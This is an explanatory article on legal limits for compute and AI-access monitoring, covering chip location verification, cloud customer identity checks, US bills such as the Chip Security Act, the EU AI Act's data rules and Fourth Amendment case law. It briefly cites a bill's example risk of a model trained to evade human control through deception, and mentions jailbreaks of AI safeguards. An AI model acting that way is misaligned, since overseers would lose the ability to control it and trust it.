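# Legal limits on compute and AI-access monitoring

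## What does monitoring record, and what could a law limit?

Compute is the processing power used to train or run AI models, and the chips that supply it. Compute monitoring records who holds or rents large amounts of compute, where the chips are and how much work they do. AI-access monitoring checks and records who uses an AI model, and sometimes what they do with it. Governments want these records mainly to keep advanced chips away from rival states and to learn early about dangerous AI systems. The records also describe companies, universities and private individuals, nearly all of whom have broken no rule. Lawmakers and researchers have therefore proposed legal limits to stop officials from using the records for other purposes.

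### Why compute is easy to track

Compute is easier to govern than data or trained models because chips are physical objects, while anyone can copy a dataset or a model at almost no cost. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) names four properties that make compute convenient to govern. Large-scale training is hard to hide because it takes thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that draws a great deal of power. Sellers can refuse to supply chips. Chips and their output are easy to measure. Finally, very few firms make them. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, one Taiwanese company, TSMC, made over 90 percent of the world's advanced semiconductors as of 2023. A government trying to locate compute can therefore direct most of its questions to a handful of companies.

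The safety case for monitoring starts from the fact that governments otherwise see little of advanced AI development. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) points out that this work takes place mostly inside private companies, and that officials often depend on what those companies choose to report. Records from the firms that rent out compute would let officials check those reports and trace a culprit after an incident. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) argues that governments may need to act in advance against harms too large to compensate afterwards. Smuggling is a more everyday reason for monitoring. The research group C4ADS (2026) mapped the routes by which restricted Nvidia chips still reach China, including university purchases, and Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*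 reports that vendors at a market in Shenzhen sell controlled chips openly. The case for monitoring is weakest for small specialised models. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a hundredth of the compute of a model like GPT-4, so monitoring only very large users would miss a dangerous system of that size.

The worry about state power is what a government could do once it has the records. Heim and colleagues, who favour governing compute, warned that intrusive measures could infringe civil liberties and entrench authoritarian regimes. A government can already withdraw access to the strongest models at short notice. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, to cut off every foreign national from two of them, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign staff, and the letter gave no specific details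 of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). To comply, the company switched both models off for all customers. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June, as Miller reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). The episode gave AI companies a reason to start recording their users' nationality, which most had not needed to know. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised developers to consider whether they need controls to establish it, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

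### Four points of collection

Records begin when a chip is sold. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, has repeatedly expanded what sellers must find out. *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (Federal Register, 2025) makes chip factories vet new customers and report on newer ones. For sales of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China, BIS (2026) asks the exporter to certify, among other things, that the buyer has shown sufficient security procedures. Since 19 November 2026, under *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (BIS, 2026), exporters, foreign foundries and data centres have also had to check whether anyone in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo owns or controls their customers, even indirectly.

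Location verification is a technical or physical check that an exported chip is where its owner says it is. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would accept facility inspections, company attestations or signals from the chip, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). In the signal method, "landmark" servers in data centres around the world send the chip a message and measure how long the reply takes. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* favours this method over GPS, which is easier to fool and often fails to penetrate data-centre walls. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply after 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 kilometres of the server, and using several servers narrows the area. The record shows the chip's region but not its street address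 or what it is computing.

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study from Georgetown University, recommends that a single body keep a record of where each chip ought to be, even as chips change owners, and that a certified third party run the servers. In practice this means a central register, which could also support stronger controls. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* suggests that regulators might one day remotely lock or slow chips that turn up in the wrong place. *The Chip Security Act*, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's campaign page supporting the bill, stresses that the bill's text disclaims any requirement for a kill switch. Some tracking may already happen without a published rule. Reuters, as relayed in heise online's *US authorities allegedly secretly build location trackers into AI servers*, cited anonymous sources who said US authorities had hidden trackers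 in some server shipments.

Most people who use advanced chips rent them from a compute provider, which US rules call an infrastructure-as-a-service (IaaS) provider. Because a provider has to bill its customers, it already knows roughly who they are. A know-your-customer (KYC) rule legally requires it to verify their identities and keep, and sometimes report, the records. Providers also see how many chips a customer uses, what type, and for how long, as well as the volume of internet traffic. From this they can often tell whether a customer is training a model or running one for everyday use, without reading the customer's data. A model that serves the public needs constant traffic, while a training run mostly reads data stored nearby. Providers cannot tell what data a customer trained on, or whether the customer ran a particular safety test, without access to the customer's code and files,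 as Heim and colleagues found in their study of cloud providers.

The November 2026 BIS rule sets its threshold for these rentals at 12,000,000 units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An Nvidia H100, a common data-centre chip, counts for a little under 16,000 units, so about 760 of them reach the threshold. The restriction applies only to customers whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in one of the listed countries. But a data centre has to check a large customer to know whether the restriction applies, so its records also include customers who aren't restricted.

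Reports of large training runs identify the developer and the amount of compute used. A 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to report runs above 10^26 operations, more than anyone had then used for a single model. The order also planned to require compute providers to identify foreign customers and report those customers' largest runs. Heim and colleagues proposed extending the record-keeping to domestic customers at the same scale. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations.

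AI companies hold the most personal records. According to Anthropic's help page *Identity verification on Claude*, users who get a verification prompt must show a passport, driving licence or national identity card, and may also have to take a live selfie. A contractor, Persona, stores the images. The data can include a template of the user's facial geometry, according to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026), although a company spokesperson said the change affected only a small group of flagged accounts. Since April 2025, OpenAI has required identity documents from developers who want its advanced models, and some ordinary ChatGPT users began to see similar requests in June 2026, according to Wallstreetcn's Chinese-language report *什么！ChatGPT也要刷脸实名认证了？*. AI companies also keep usage logs. Anthropic required customer data for Fable 5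 to be kept for 30 days so that its staff could study and stop "jailbreaks", ways of getting round a model's safeguards.

These records differ enormously in what they give away about a person. The table runs from the least revealing to the most.

| Record | Usual holder | What a reader could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Chip location | Exporter, chip designer or third party | The region where the hardware sits |
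| Chip-hours, chip types, traffic | Compute provider | The size of a job, and whether it was probably training |
| Training-run report | Developer and regulator | Which organisation built a large model, and with how much compute |
| Customer identity, ownership and billing | Seller or compute provider | Who paid, and who stands behind them |
| Identity document and face scan | AI company or its contractor | A named person's face, age and often nationality |
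| Prompts and answers | AI company | What that person asked, wrote or worried about |

The order holds for private people. A company may care far more about its chip-hours, because a competitor could use them to work out how big its next model is. The order also holds only while the files are kept separate. Chip-hour records don't include names, but anyone who can match a customer number to the billing file can find the customer's name.

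### The path of one record

A hypothetical case helps distinguish the different limits. A language lab at an American university rents 2,000 H100 chips for six weeks. The provider records the university's name, the professor who signed, the account that paid and a total of about two million chip-hours. In this example, the law requires providers to report every rental of more than 1,000 chips to the chip regulator. The regulator's staff know that universities have been one route for restricted chips into China, so they ask for the name and nationality of everyone with a login. They find nothing wrong and close the matter. A year later, an immigration agency looking for foreign students who may have breached their visas asks the regulator for the file.

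The lab's data has come to be used for a different purpose without anyone hacking or lying. This is usually called function creep, the gradual use of a system or its data for purposes it was not set up for. A law could interrupt this process at several points.

Data minimisation, a rule against collecting more data than the purpose needs, limits what a regulator can collect. If the university's ownership was enough to settle the export question, the regulator could not have asked for the students' nationalities under this rule, and the immigration agency would have found little of interest. A size threshold also limits collection. At a realistic 4 × 10^14 operations a second per chip, the lab's six weeks of computing come to about 3 × 10^24 operations. That is under a third of the EU's threshold and about 3 percent of the old American one, so a reporting rule for training runs above either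 threshold would not have covered the lab. Heim and colleagues argued that KYC checks on direct buyers of large amounts of compute would put almost no privacy burden on consumers. That is probably right, though the checks would also apply to a lab with thirty students, since it is a direct buyer.

A retention limit restricts storage by setting a date or event after which the holder must delete a record. If the regulator had been required to delete the file when it closed its inquiry, the file would have been gone by the time the immigration agency sought it. But the provider has its own copy for billing, so the agency could still seek that copy if the limit bound only the regulator.

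A warrant requirement limits sharing. A warrant is a judge's permission to search, and American officials normally get one by showing probable cause to expect evidence of a crime. The immigration agency would have to show this about a particular student before anyone handed over the file. Without such a rule, the agency might only need to ask, partly because of the third-party doctrine, under which people in the US generally lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they give to a company. A rule written for demands on companies may not cover a request from one agency to another.

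Purpose limitation forbids using data collected for one stated purpose for another. Even if the immigration agency had the lab's file, it could not lawfully use it to build a visa case. A ban on using data against speech or politics is narrower because it forbids only those uses. If the students had organised a protest, the ban would keep the file out of an investigation into the protest, but it would not stop the immigration agency from using the file in a visa case.

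An audit is an outside check on who opened which records and why, which makes searches harder to conceal. An official can still look up a lab, but has to expect questions if the system logs every search and an independent inspector reads the logs. Audits need to be combined with other limits, because an inspector with no rule to apply can report only that somebody opened a file.

### Confidentiality and purpose limitation

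A confidentiality clause stops information from being published, but it is not a purpose limit, which would restrict how the information can be used. For example, the instructions for commenting on the November 2026 BIS rule let people mark business secrets as confidential if they also supply a second version for the public website. The instructions do not address what another department might do with the confidential version.

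In the lab's case, a confidentiality clause would keep the file from journalists and rival universities. It might not stop the immigration agency from using the file against the students, because officials at both agencies could do that while keeping it secret. A purpose limit would prevent that use, but not every disclosure. If the regulator had found smuggling and named the lab in a public enforcement notice, it would have made the file public while staying within its purpose. A law that aims to prevent both outcomes needs both rules.

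Company policies raise the same question of wording. Anthropic tells users that it will "only use your verification data to confirm who you are". Later, the same page also allows the data to be used to meet the company's legal and safety obligations, and lets Persona use it to improve fraud prevention. Anthropic also promises not to share the data with anyone else, except in response to valid legal process. A company cannot exempt itself from that process, and its policy does not bind an agency that has obtained the data.

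## Which limits have been proposed, and which are in the rules?

Researchers have proposed many limits on monitoring, but lawmakers have written few of them into rules or bills. The most common safeguard by far is a confidentiality clause, which keeps company information from the public. Clauses on what officials may do with the records are rare. Of the texts discussed here, only the EU's AI Act and an American bill on chatbots and children limit how long data can be kept.

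### Five principles for governing compute

Sastry, Heim and colleagues, whose 2024 study made the case for governing compute, also set out five principles for keeping the controls narrow:

- Leave out small-scale AI computing, and computing that has nothing to do with AI.
- Adopt practices and technologies that protect privacy.
- Use controls on compute only where there is good reason to act before any harm occurs.
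- Revisit regularly which chips and computers the controls cover.
- Attach substantive and procedural safeguards to every control.

The last principle is the most relevant to limits on monitoring. The study suggested that a law could restrict what information a regulator may request, and from whom. It also listed procedural safeguards: public comment on draft rules, protection for whistleblowers, an inspector general inside the regulator, court review and public reports. The study only outlines these measures, so a legislator who wanted to adopt them would still have to decide how long the regulator keeps a file, which agencies may see it and which uses are prohibited.

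Lawmakers have adopted the principle on size most readily. The EU's threshold, the revoked American one and the chip-speed threshold in the November 2026 BIS rule all exempt small users. Thresholds are probably popular because they are easy to write and save companies and regulators work, but they don't protect customers who exceed them.

A few rules and bills also provide for regular review. The European Commission can adjust the EU threshold as technology changes, and one American bill would let its new powers expire after ten years. On privacy, the rules and bills mostly ask officials to study the issue or consult on it. Procedural safeguards have been adopted least, and the Chip Security Act would waive some of them.

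### Identity checks on cloud customers

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a know-your-customer (KYC) rule for cloud computing, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*. American compute providers, and the foreign companies that resell their services, would have had to verify the identity of every foreign customer. They would also have had to record each customer's name, address, means and source of payment, email address and telephone number, along with the IP address, date and time of each login.

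The identity checks had no size threshold, which departed sharply from the principle of leaving small users out. A foreign student renting one small server would have gone through the same process as a company renting ten thousand chips. Providers would also have had to establish which customers were American in order to identify the foreign ones.

A second, narrower part of the proposal would have required providers to report a foreign customer's training run to Commerce if the resulting model could help with malicious cyber activity. The report would have covered the customer's identity and security practices, and the run's estimated compute and expected dates.

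The proposal would have required providers to store the files securely and restrict outsiders' access, except where the law allowed it. Providers would also have had to keep the files for at least two years after the customer closed or last used the account, with no maximum. President Trump's revocation of the 2023 AI order removed the instruction behind the training-run reports, but the identity checks rest on an earlier order, from January 2021. A proposed rule is not binding until the agency issues a final one.

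California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required monitoring only of customers who rented enough compute to train a "covered model", meaning one that took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train. It would not have covered the language lab in the earlier example. The operator of the computing cluster would have had to record the customer's identity, payment details, contact details, business purpose, internet addresses and access times, and assess whether the customer meant to train such a model.

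SB 1047 also had an unusual data-minimisation provision, which let an operator set reasonable requirements to avoid collecting personal information it would not otherwise hold. For instance, a corporate customer could give corporate contact details instead of naming an individual. For most customers of that size, the regulator would have lost no useful information, since the company is what matters. The bill allowed operators to do this but did not require it. It also made them keep records of their checks for seven years and give them to the state's Attorney General on request. These requests did not need a judge's approval, and the bill did not restrict what the Attorney General did with the records.

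In his veto message, Newsom gave a different reason. He objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous. That is a problem for anyone who relies on size thresholds to protect privacy. If regulators decide that the danger lies in smaller models, the obvious response is to lower the threshold, and each reduction brings in customers who are more like the language lab than like OpenAI. California's later law on frontier models, SB 53, has no customer clause.

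The broadest and shortest of the cloud texts is the U.S. House of Representatives' *To require know your customer rules for United States cloud computing companies* (2026), a five-page draft by Representative Josh Gottheimer from January 2026. It would have Commerce require American compute providers to verify their foreign customers' identities. If "an entity associated with a specified foreign entity" uses the service, the provider would send the verification to the intelligence community and to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the civilian agency that helps defend American networks.

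The scope of that sentence depends on two terms. The draft takes "specified foreign entity" from the tax code, where it includes citizens of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea who are not also US citizens or permanent residents. The draft does not define "associated with". A Canadian start-up with a Chinese co-founder might well qualify, and its identity file would then go to intelligence agencies even though nobody suspected it of anything.

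The draft's purpose is also unclear. Its title refers to foreign entities that train AI models in American data centres, but its operative clauses never mention training. They require Commerce and the intelligence community to decide whether a customer is using the service for malicious cyber activity, and Commerce must bar the customer if they find that it is. A yearly report to Congress would describe the types of use that all customers, including Americans, make of cloud services. Someone would have to collect that information, perhaps only as totals, though the draft doesn't require that limit.

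As drafted, the text requires intelligence agencies to receive identity records, but it sets no size threshold, no deletion date and no restriction on how the agencies may use the records or whom they may share them with. Commerce would have 180 days to write regulations, which could add some of these limits.

### Control of remote access

Export law developed around the shipping of goods, but someone in Shanghai can rent a chip in Malaysia without anything being shipped. The U.S. Senate's *Remote Access Security Act* (2025), introduced in December 2025 by two Republicans and two Democrats, would let the Commerce Department control such remote rentals. The U.S. House of Representatives passed its own *Remote Access Security Act* (2026) in January 2026.

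Under the Senate version, Commerce could control remote use of a chip only if three conditions are met. First, the user must be a "foreign person of concern", which covers the governments of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, entities with their headquarters or ultimate parent in those countries, and persons under those governments' jurisdiction. Second, the user must reach the chip through a cloud service, from outside the United States and from somewhere other than the chip's location. Third, the Secretary of Commerce must determine that the use has demonstrated a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

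The bill's examples of such a risk include training a model that makes it much easier to build biological or nuclear weapons, training one that evades human control through deception, and running surveillance designed to undermine human rights. The words "such as by" introduce the list, so the Secretary could also act on a risk that is not on it. But an official must still identify a danger before using the power, which roughly matches the principle about acting in advance.

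These conditions limit the power to control access but not the use of data. The bill creates no explicit duty to keep customer records, but a provider cannot refuse a foreign person of concern without identifying its customers, which can be difficult when a company is owned through several holding companies. The bill would therefore lead to a good deal of record-keeping without a clause to govern it. Its only privacy provision requires a report within a year, which must include recommendations on maximising privacy for entities that apply for licences. That would help a cloud company keep its business plans private, but the provision does not mention the company's customers.

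The expiry date is useful because Commerce's authority to control remote access would end ten years after enactment unless Congress voted again to keep it. Expiry would not delete the records, however, because nothing in the bill limits how long they can be kept to how long the authority lasts.

BIS issued a rule in November 2026, without waiting for Congress, that restricts large rentals of chip capacity. The export regulations that the rule amends have long required companies to keep records of covered transactions for at least five years.

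### The Chip Security Act

Of the American bills that provide for a government register, the Chip Security Act has come closest to becoming law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 26 March 2026 (*Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, House Foreign Affairs Committee, 2026). The vote was 42 to 0, according to *Bipartisan Huizenga Legislation to Curb AI Chip Smuggling Passes Committee* (Office of Representative Bill Huizenga).

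Huizenga then rewrote the bill as the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), a 28 June amendment to the annual defence bill. Its main provision directs Commerce to require, within a year, that exported data-centre chips carry or come with a way to verify that nobody has illegally diverted them.

The amendment would let Commerce collect data in two ways. Under one clause, Commerce may require a report when a check fails to confirm that a chip is still where it should be, after a reasonable time for repairs, so the government would receive reports only on doubtful chips. Under another, Commerce may keep a record of every covered chip, with "the location and current end-user of each such product". The great majority of entries would concern chips that nobody has smuggled. Commerce could obtain this information from anyone involved in designing, making,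 selling, guarding, distributing or exporting the chips.

The amendment includes a small element of data minimisation, because Commerce could demand only "the information needed to maintain the record". This is a weak test, since the record itself is so broad. A stronger rule would require officials to show why exception reports were not enough, but the amendment does not require this before Commerce builds the register.

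Supporters often point to the bill's rules of construction, which list things that nothing in the bill "may be construed to direct the Secretary to" do. The list includes requiring a kill switch, requiring location verification that needs physical changes to hardware, and applying the section's requirements to chips in the United States. These clauses are weaker than a ban, because the Secretary may still be free to do these things under another power. To keep American chips out of the register for good, Congress would have to write that the Secretary "may not" include them.

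The drafting leaves some doubt about whether the register covers only exported chips. The clauses on verifying chips and demanding information refer to chips that have gone abroad or are on their way there, but the register clause refers to covered chips. A court would probably read the three clauses together and limit the register to exports, especially given the rule of construction. A domestic register would also be hard to fill, because the information clause doesn't extend to chips that stay in the country. Still, adding the word "exported" to the register clause would remove the doubt.

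The word "privacy" appears several times in the amendment, mostly to little effect. Commerce must consult privacy experts, among many others, and explain how the rules would work in countries with data-privacy laws, which protects foreigners more than Americans. One paragraph is headed "Privacy and cybersecurity", but it only requires the Secretary to prioritise reducing confidentiality and cybersecurity risk, and it applies only to later upgrades of the tracking methods.

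Other parts of the amendment show that Congress can write detailed procedural checks. Before waiving the tracking requirements to protect American competitiveness, the Secretary must consult three other departments, give Congress 30 days' notice and supply a quantitative analysis. An official who searched the register for a particular company would not have to do any of this. The amendment has no retention limit, no warrant requirement, no ban on using the data against speech or politics, and no audit of who has viewed it.

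Two of the five principles survive in recognisable form. The definition leaves out chips that makers do not design or market for data centres, so gaming computers would not enter the record. The Secretary must also routinely modify the definition to keep such chips out. But the list of "destinations of concern" consists of countries under a US arms embargo and any other country the Secretary chooses, so the purpose of the tracking can grow without a new law.

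Another clause would apply section 1762 of the Export Control Reform Act, the 2018 law behind most US export controls. That section exempts export-control decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including its rules on public comment and the usual route to court review. Sastry and colleagues had named both as safeguards. The amendment restores some public consultation by requiring Commerce to publish proposed regulations and seek feedback on them, but it does not restore court review.

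Since June the Chip Security Act has advanced more in the Senate than in the House. Ripon Advance's *LaHood’s priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026) reports that the House passed its defence bill on 22 July. The House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800* lists an amendment by Huizenga among those adopted in packages, but it concerns missile technology for Australia and Britain. In the Senate, the leadership's package of changes to the defence bill was to include the act, according to a July news item that the Office of Senator Jim Banks republished as *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026).

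On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed a group of chip bills for the first time, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China in Must-Pass Defence Bill* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Scott's was the last approval needed and that the compromise defence bill could appear within days. It also describes language on remote access in a companion measure, the AI Overwatch Act. The compromise may differ from the June text, and the first thing to check is whether it includes the register clause.

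Contracts may create a kind of register anyway. Faisal also reports that Nvidia will require specialised cloud companies outside the United States to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for US government audits. Limits in the Chip Security Act would not automatically cover data that a company collects under its own terms of sale.

### What the confidentiality clauses protect

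The June amendment and the Remote Access Security Act both rely on an existing confidentiality clause, section 1761(h) of the Export Control Reform Act. The clause covers information that companies submit or officials obtain through licence applications, record-keeping and reporting duties, investigations and other work under the Act. Commerce must withhold this information from the public, even when someone files a freedom-of-information request, unless the Secretary decides that releasing it is in the national interest. The Senate's remote-access bill would extend the clause to licences for providing remote access.

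This protects an exporter from rivals, who cannot use a public-records request to learn who bought its chips. But the same section's rules on sharing mostly favor disclosure. Congressional committees can obtain the information. Agencies that hold information relevant to enforcing export controls must pass it to the other agencies that enforce them, subject to the protection of intelligence and law-enforcement sources.

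One of those other agencies is Homeland Security Investigations, which investigates export crimes and is part of Immigration and Customs Enforcement. The language lab's file might therefore properly reach the immigration agency as part of a smuggling inquiry. The sharing rule is about enforcing export controls, so it would not by itself justify sending the file for a visa case. But section 1761(h) does not forbid the agency from using the file for a visa case after receiving it, so the lab would have to look for protection in another law.

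The Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence, has a somewhat stricter confidentiality clause. The Biden administration used the Act to require reports on large training runs. Under section 705, a company can request confidential treatment for information it submits. Officials may not then publish or disclose it unless the president determines that withholding it would be against the interest of national defence. Anyone who wilfully breaks this rule faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both.

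Section 705 also restricts how an inquiry begins. The president must issue regulations ensuring that officials define its scope and purpose in advance and check whether another agency already has adequate data. This is an old and sensible form of minimisation that would suit compute monitoring. However, it applies when information is collected, and defining a purpose in advance does not commit officials to using the answers only for that purpose. It is also unclear whether "disclose" covers a transfer from one department to another. The Act remains important, and the House adopted an amendment to reauthorise it during its 2026 debate on the defence bill, according to the House Republican Cloakroom.

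Article 78 of the EU's AI Act goes furthest. It begins with confidentiality rules that protect trade secrets, source code, inspections and national security. Its second paragraph adds two duties that none of the American compute texts imposes on a regulator. Authorities may request only data that is "strictly necessary" for assessing the risk of AI systems and exercising their powers under the Act, and they must delete the data as soon as they no longer need it for the purpose they obtained it for.

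A European regulator holding the lab's file would therefore have struggled to justify asking about every student's nationality. It would also have had to delete the file after closing the matter, unless another law required the regulator to keep it.

Article 78 also has gaps. The authority that wants the data decides, at least initially, whether it needs it. The article does not override duties to provide information under national criminal law, and it allows regulators to exchange information with each other and, under confidentiality agreements, with regulators outside the EU. Its deletion rule refers to the original purpose but does not expressly bar using the data for another. General EU data-protection law fills part of that gap for personal data, but it does little to protect data on a company's chip-hours.

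### Limits on checking who uses a model

The strictest recent American measure on AI access was the June 2026 directive that barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It did not set up a monitoring programme and contained no published limits on data.

Nationality matters because US export law has long treated the release of controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States as an export to that person's country. Universities and chip companies have dealt with this rule for decades by checking a few hundred employees or students. Applying the same rule to a chatbot would mean checking millions of customers. Anthropic has since given notice that it may collect data on users' nationality.

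This route to monitoring is awkward because no legislature has to decide what the company collects. The government restricts access, the company collects whatever it needs to comply, and the safeguards are those in the company's privacy policy. Future directives of this kind could set conditions, such as requiring the company to record only whether a user passed the check and not the user's nationality. There is no sign that the June order set any conditions.

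The GUARD Act, by contrast, includes limits on data use in the bill itself. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced it in October 2025 to keep minors away from AI "companions", chatbots that simulate friendship or romance. Providers of AI chatbots would have to give every user an account and verify each user's age with stronger evidence than a typed birth date, such as a government identity document. Under the version introduced, they would have to collect no more age data than is minimally necessary, protect it with encryption and other security measures, and keep it no longer than is reasonably necessary. They could not share it with or sell it to any other entity.

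As written, these are the tightest limits in any of the American texts. But the same bill would require adults to prove their age before using a chatbot, which most have never had to do, so the total amount of sensitive data collected would still rise. The bill also lets a company collect and keep what it reasonably needs to verify age "or maintain compliance" with the Act. A cautious lawyer could read those last words as a reason to keep copies of passports for years, in case a regulator later asks for proof that the checks took place. A clause allowing companies to prove compliance with a record of the result, such as "verified as over 18 on 3 March", would remove that reason.

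The ban on sharing is broader than anything in the compute bills, but it is still a duty on companies and covers only the age data. None of the four duties covers what a user typed into the chatbot, which reveals far more than the age data.

The table shows which kinds of limit each text includes. "None" means that the provision itself has no such limit, though other laws may still apply.

| Text | Confidentiality | Purpose limitation | Data minimisation | Retention limit | Warrant, speech ban or audit of searches |
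|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIS cloud proposal, 2024 | Providers restrict outsiders' access | None | None for identity checks | None; minimum of two years | None |
| California SB 1047, vetoed 2024 | None for customer files | None | Very large customers only; corporate contacts allowed | None; minimum of seven years | None |
| Remote Access Security Act, Senate version | Section 1761(h), extended to remote access | Limits the power, not the data | None; report on applicants' privacy | None; the power expires after ten years | None |
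| Gottheimer draft, 2026 | None | None | Foreign customers only, of any size | None | None |
| Chip Security amendment, June 2026 | Section 1761(h) | None | Data-centre chips; information "needed" for the register | None | None |
| Export Control Reform Act, section 1761(h) | Yes, with a national-interest exception | None; enforcement agencies must share | None | None; regulations set a five-year minimum | None |
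| Defense Production Act, section 705 | On request, with criminal penalties | Officials define the purpose before asking | Officials check for existing data first | None | None |
| EU AI Act, Article 78 | Yes | Partial, through the deletion rule | Only "strictly necessary" data | Delete when no longer needed | None |
| GUARD Act, as introduced | No sharing of age data | Partial, through the collection and sharing rules | Only what is minimally necessary | No longer than reasonably necessary | None |

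## What does the US Constitution already protect?

None of these American rules and bills requires officials to get a warrant before looking at the records, so for now any such requirement has to come from existing law, mainly the Constitution. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, and a search for evidence of a crime is usually reasonable only with a warrant. The First Amendment protects free speech, including the right not to speak. In *Compute Monitoring* (Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, 2025), Lisa Lu applies both amendments to compute and concludes that the government can probably make compute providers report routine facts, such as who rented how many chips, but may violate the Constitution if it makes them read customers' files or break their encryption.

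The Supreme Court decided *Chatrie v. United States*, a case on phone location data, in June 2026, after Lu wrote. The decision strengthens the argument for protecting customers' files, but does much less for names, bills and chip-hours, which are most of what compute monitoring collects.

### When does a provider act for the government?

The Fourth Amendment restricts the government, not private companies. If a cloud company searches a customer's files for its own reasons and passes on what it finds, officials can look at the same material without a warrant. But if the company searches mainly to help the government, it becomes the government's agent, and the Fourth Amendment applies to the search. Lu therefore begins by asking whether a monitoring law would turn compute providers into government agents.

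The closest precedents concern images of child sexual abuse. Federal law requires online platforms to report any such images they discover, but not to search for them. In *United States v. Miller* (2020), Google had searched anyway by matching hash values, short codes that identify copies of known files. The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that Google was not a government agent because no statute compelled the matching. It distinguished the duty to report from a law that would compel or encourage Google to scan its customers' files. In *United States v. Bebris* (2021), the Seventh Circuit accepted Facebook's bare statement that it had an independent business purpose for monitoring its platform.

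Lu argues that by that reasoning, the 2024 Commerce proposal would not have made providers government agents, since it asked them to report only the foreign training runs they knew about. But a law that ordered them to examine training data for signs of a dangerous model would impose a duty to search. Providers might reply that they were only enforcing their own terms, which already ban harmful uses. A similar argument worked for Facebook, but Facebook was not searching under a legal duty. There is also no public sign that the big providers inspect customers' models today, so a provider that began when the law took effect would struggle to show that it had its own reasons for doing so.

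Whether a company's search counts as a government search could vary by region, because the Supreme Court has set no clear test. The Fifth, Ninth and Eleventh Circuits ask whether the government knew of the search and went along with it, and whether the company meant to help the government. The Sixth and Eighth ask whether the company performed a public function, acted under compulsion or cooperated with the government. A legal duty to search would easily count as compulsion. Motive is harder to judge, since some employees may want to help the police while others want to protect the business.

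Even when a company is not a government agent, officials may not search further than the company did. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), the Ninth Circuit held that officials searched further than Google had when they viewed files that its software had flagged but no employee had opened. The Tenth Circuit reached a similar result in *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), about an email that AOL had not examined. The Sixth Circuit disagreed in *Miller*, relying on a finding that Google's matching was reliable enough that officials learned nothing new by opening the files.

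That reasoning would be hard to extend to compute. A hash match identifies a file that somebody has already seen and classified, whereas monitoring software flags a training run as suspicious based only on indirect signs. Officials who opened the customer's files would learn much that nobody at the provider knew. A provider could have an employee check each flagged run first, which would let officials see whatever the employee saw. But the more checking a provider does because of a monitoring law, the more it looks like the government's agent.

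### What can customers expect to stay private?

To claim Fourth Amendment protection, a customer must normally have expected privacy, and a court must find that expectation reasonable. Cloud customers can easily show that they expected privacy. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all offer encryption, and Amazon and Microsoft let customers keep the keys. All three also offer confidential computing, which isolates data in protected hardware during processing so that even the provider cannot read it. Microsoft says it does not build backdoors or give governments its encryption keys.

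Courts have not settled whether people have a reasonable expectation of privacy in encrypted data stored in the cloud. Many commentators compare encryption to a locked briefcase, because courts have long protected closed containers whose owners took steps to hide the contents. In 2009, a federal court in Texas likened encrypted files to opaque containers.

The law professor Orin Kerr rejected the comparison between encryption and a lock in a 2001 article. He argued that encryption resembles writing in code or in a foreign language, and that the Fourth Amendment has never stopped officials from working out what such a text means. On this view, encryption makes data hard to read but gives its owner no new right. Kerr's critics answer that a clever reader can translate a letter or crack a simple cipher, but nobody can guess a modern encryption key, so encryption shuts people out much as a lock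 does. They add that some of the cases Kerr cited depended on other facts, such as the owner having abandoned the item.

Kerr's argument is strongest when officials already hold the encrypted data lawfully and only need to decrypt it. In compute monitoring, they would first have to get the data from the provider. Customers may have a right to object at that point even if they did not use encryption, though encryption helps their case. In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), the Sixth Circuit protected the contents of emails held by an internet provider, even though the provider's terms allowed it to access them.

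Terms of service can weaken a customer's constitutional protection against searches. A California federal court held in 2020 that a OneDrive user had consented to Microsoft's scanning by accepting its terms. A New York court held that a passing mention of law enforcement was not enough for consent, but that a clear warning that the provider would actively help the police was. Kerr argues that terms of service should have no bearing on consent. According to Lu, none of the three big providers says in its terms that it will monitor customers' content for law enforcement. A monitoring law could prompt them to add such a warning, and courts might then treat every customer who clicked "accept" as having consented to the search.

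### Why are bills and usage records exposed?

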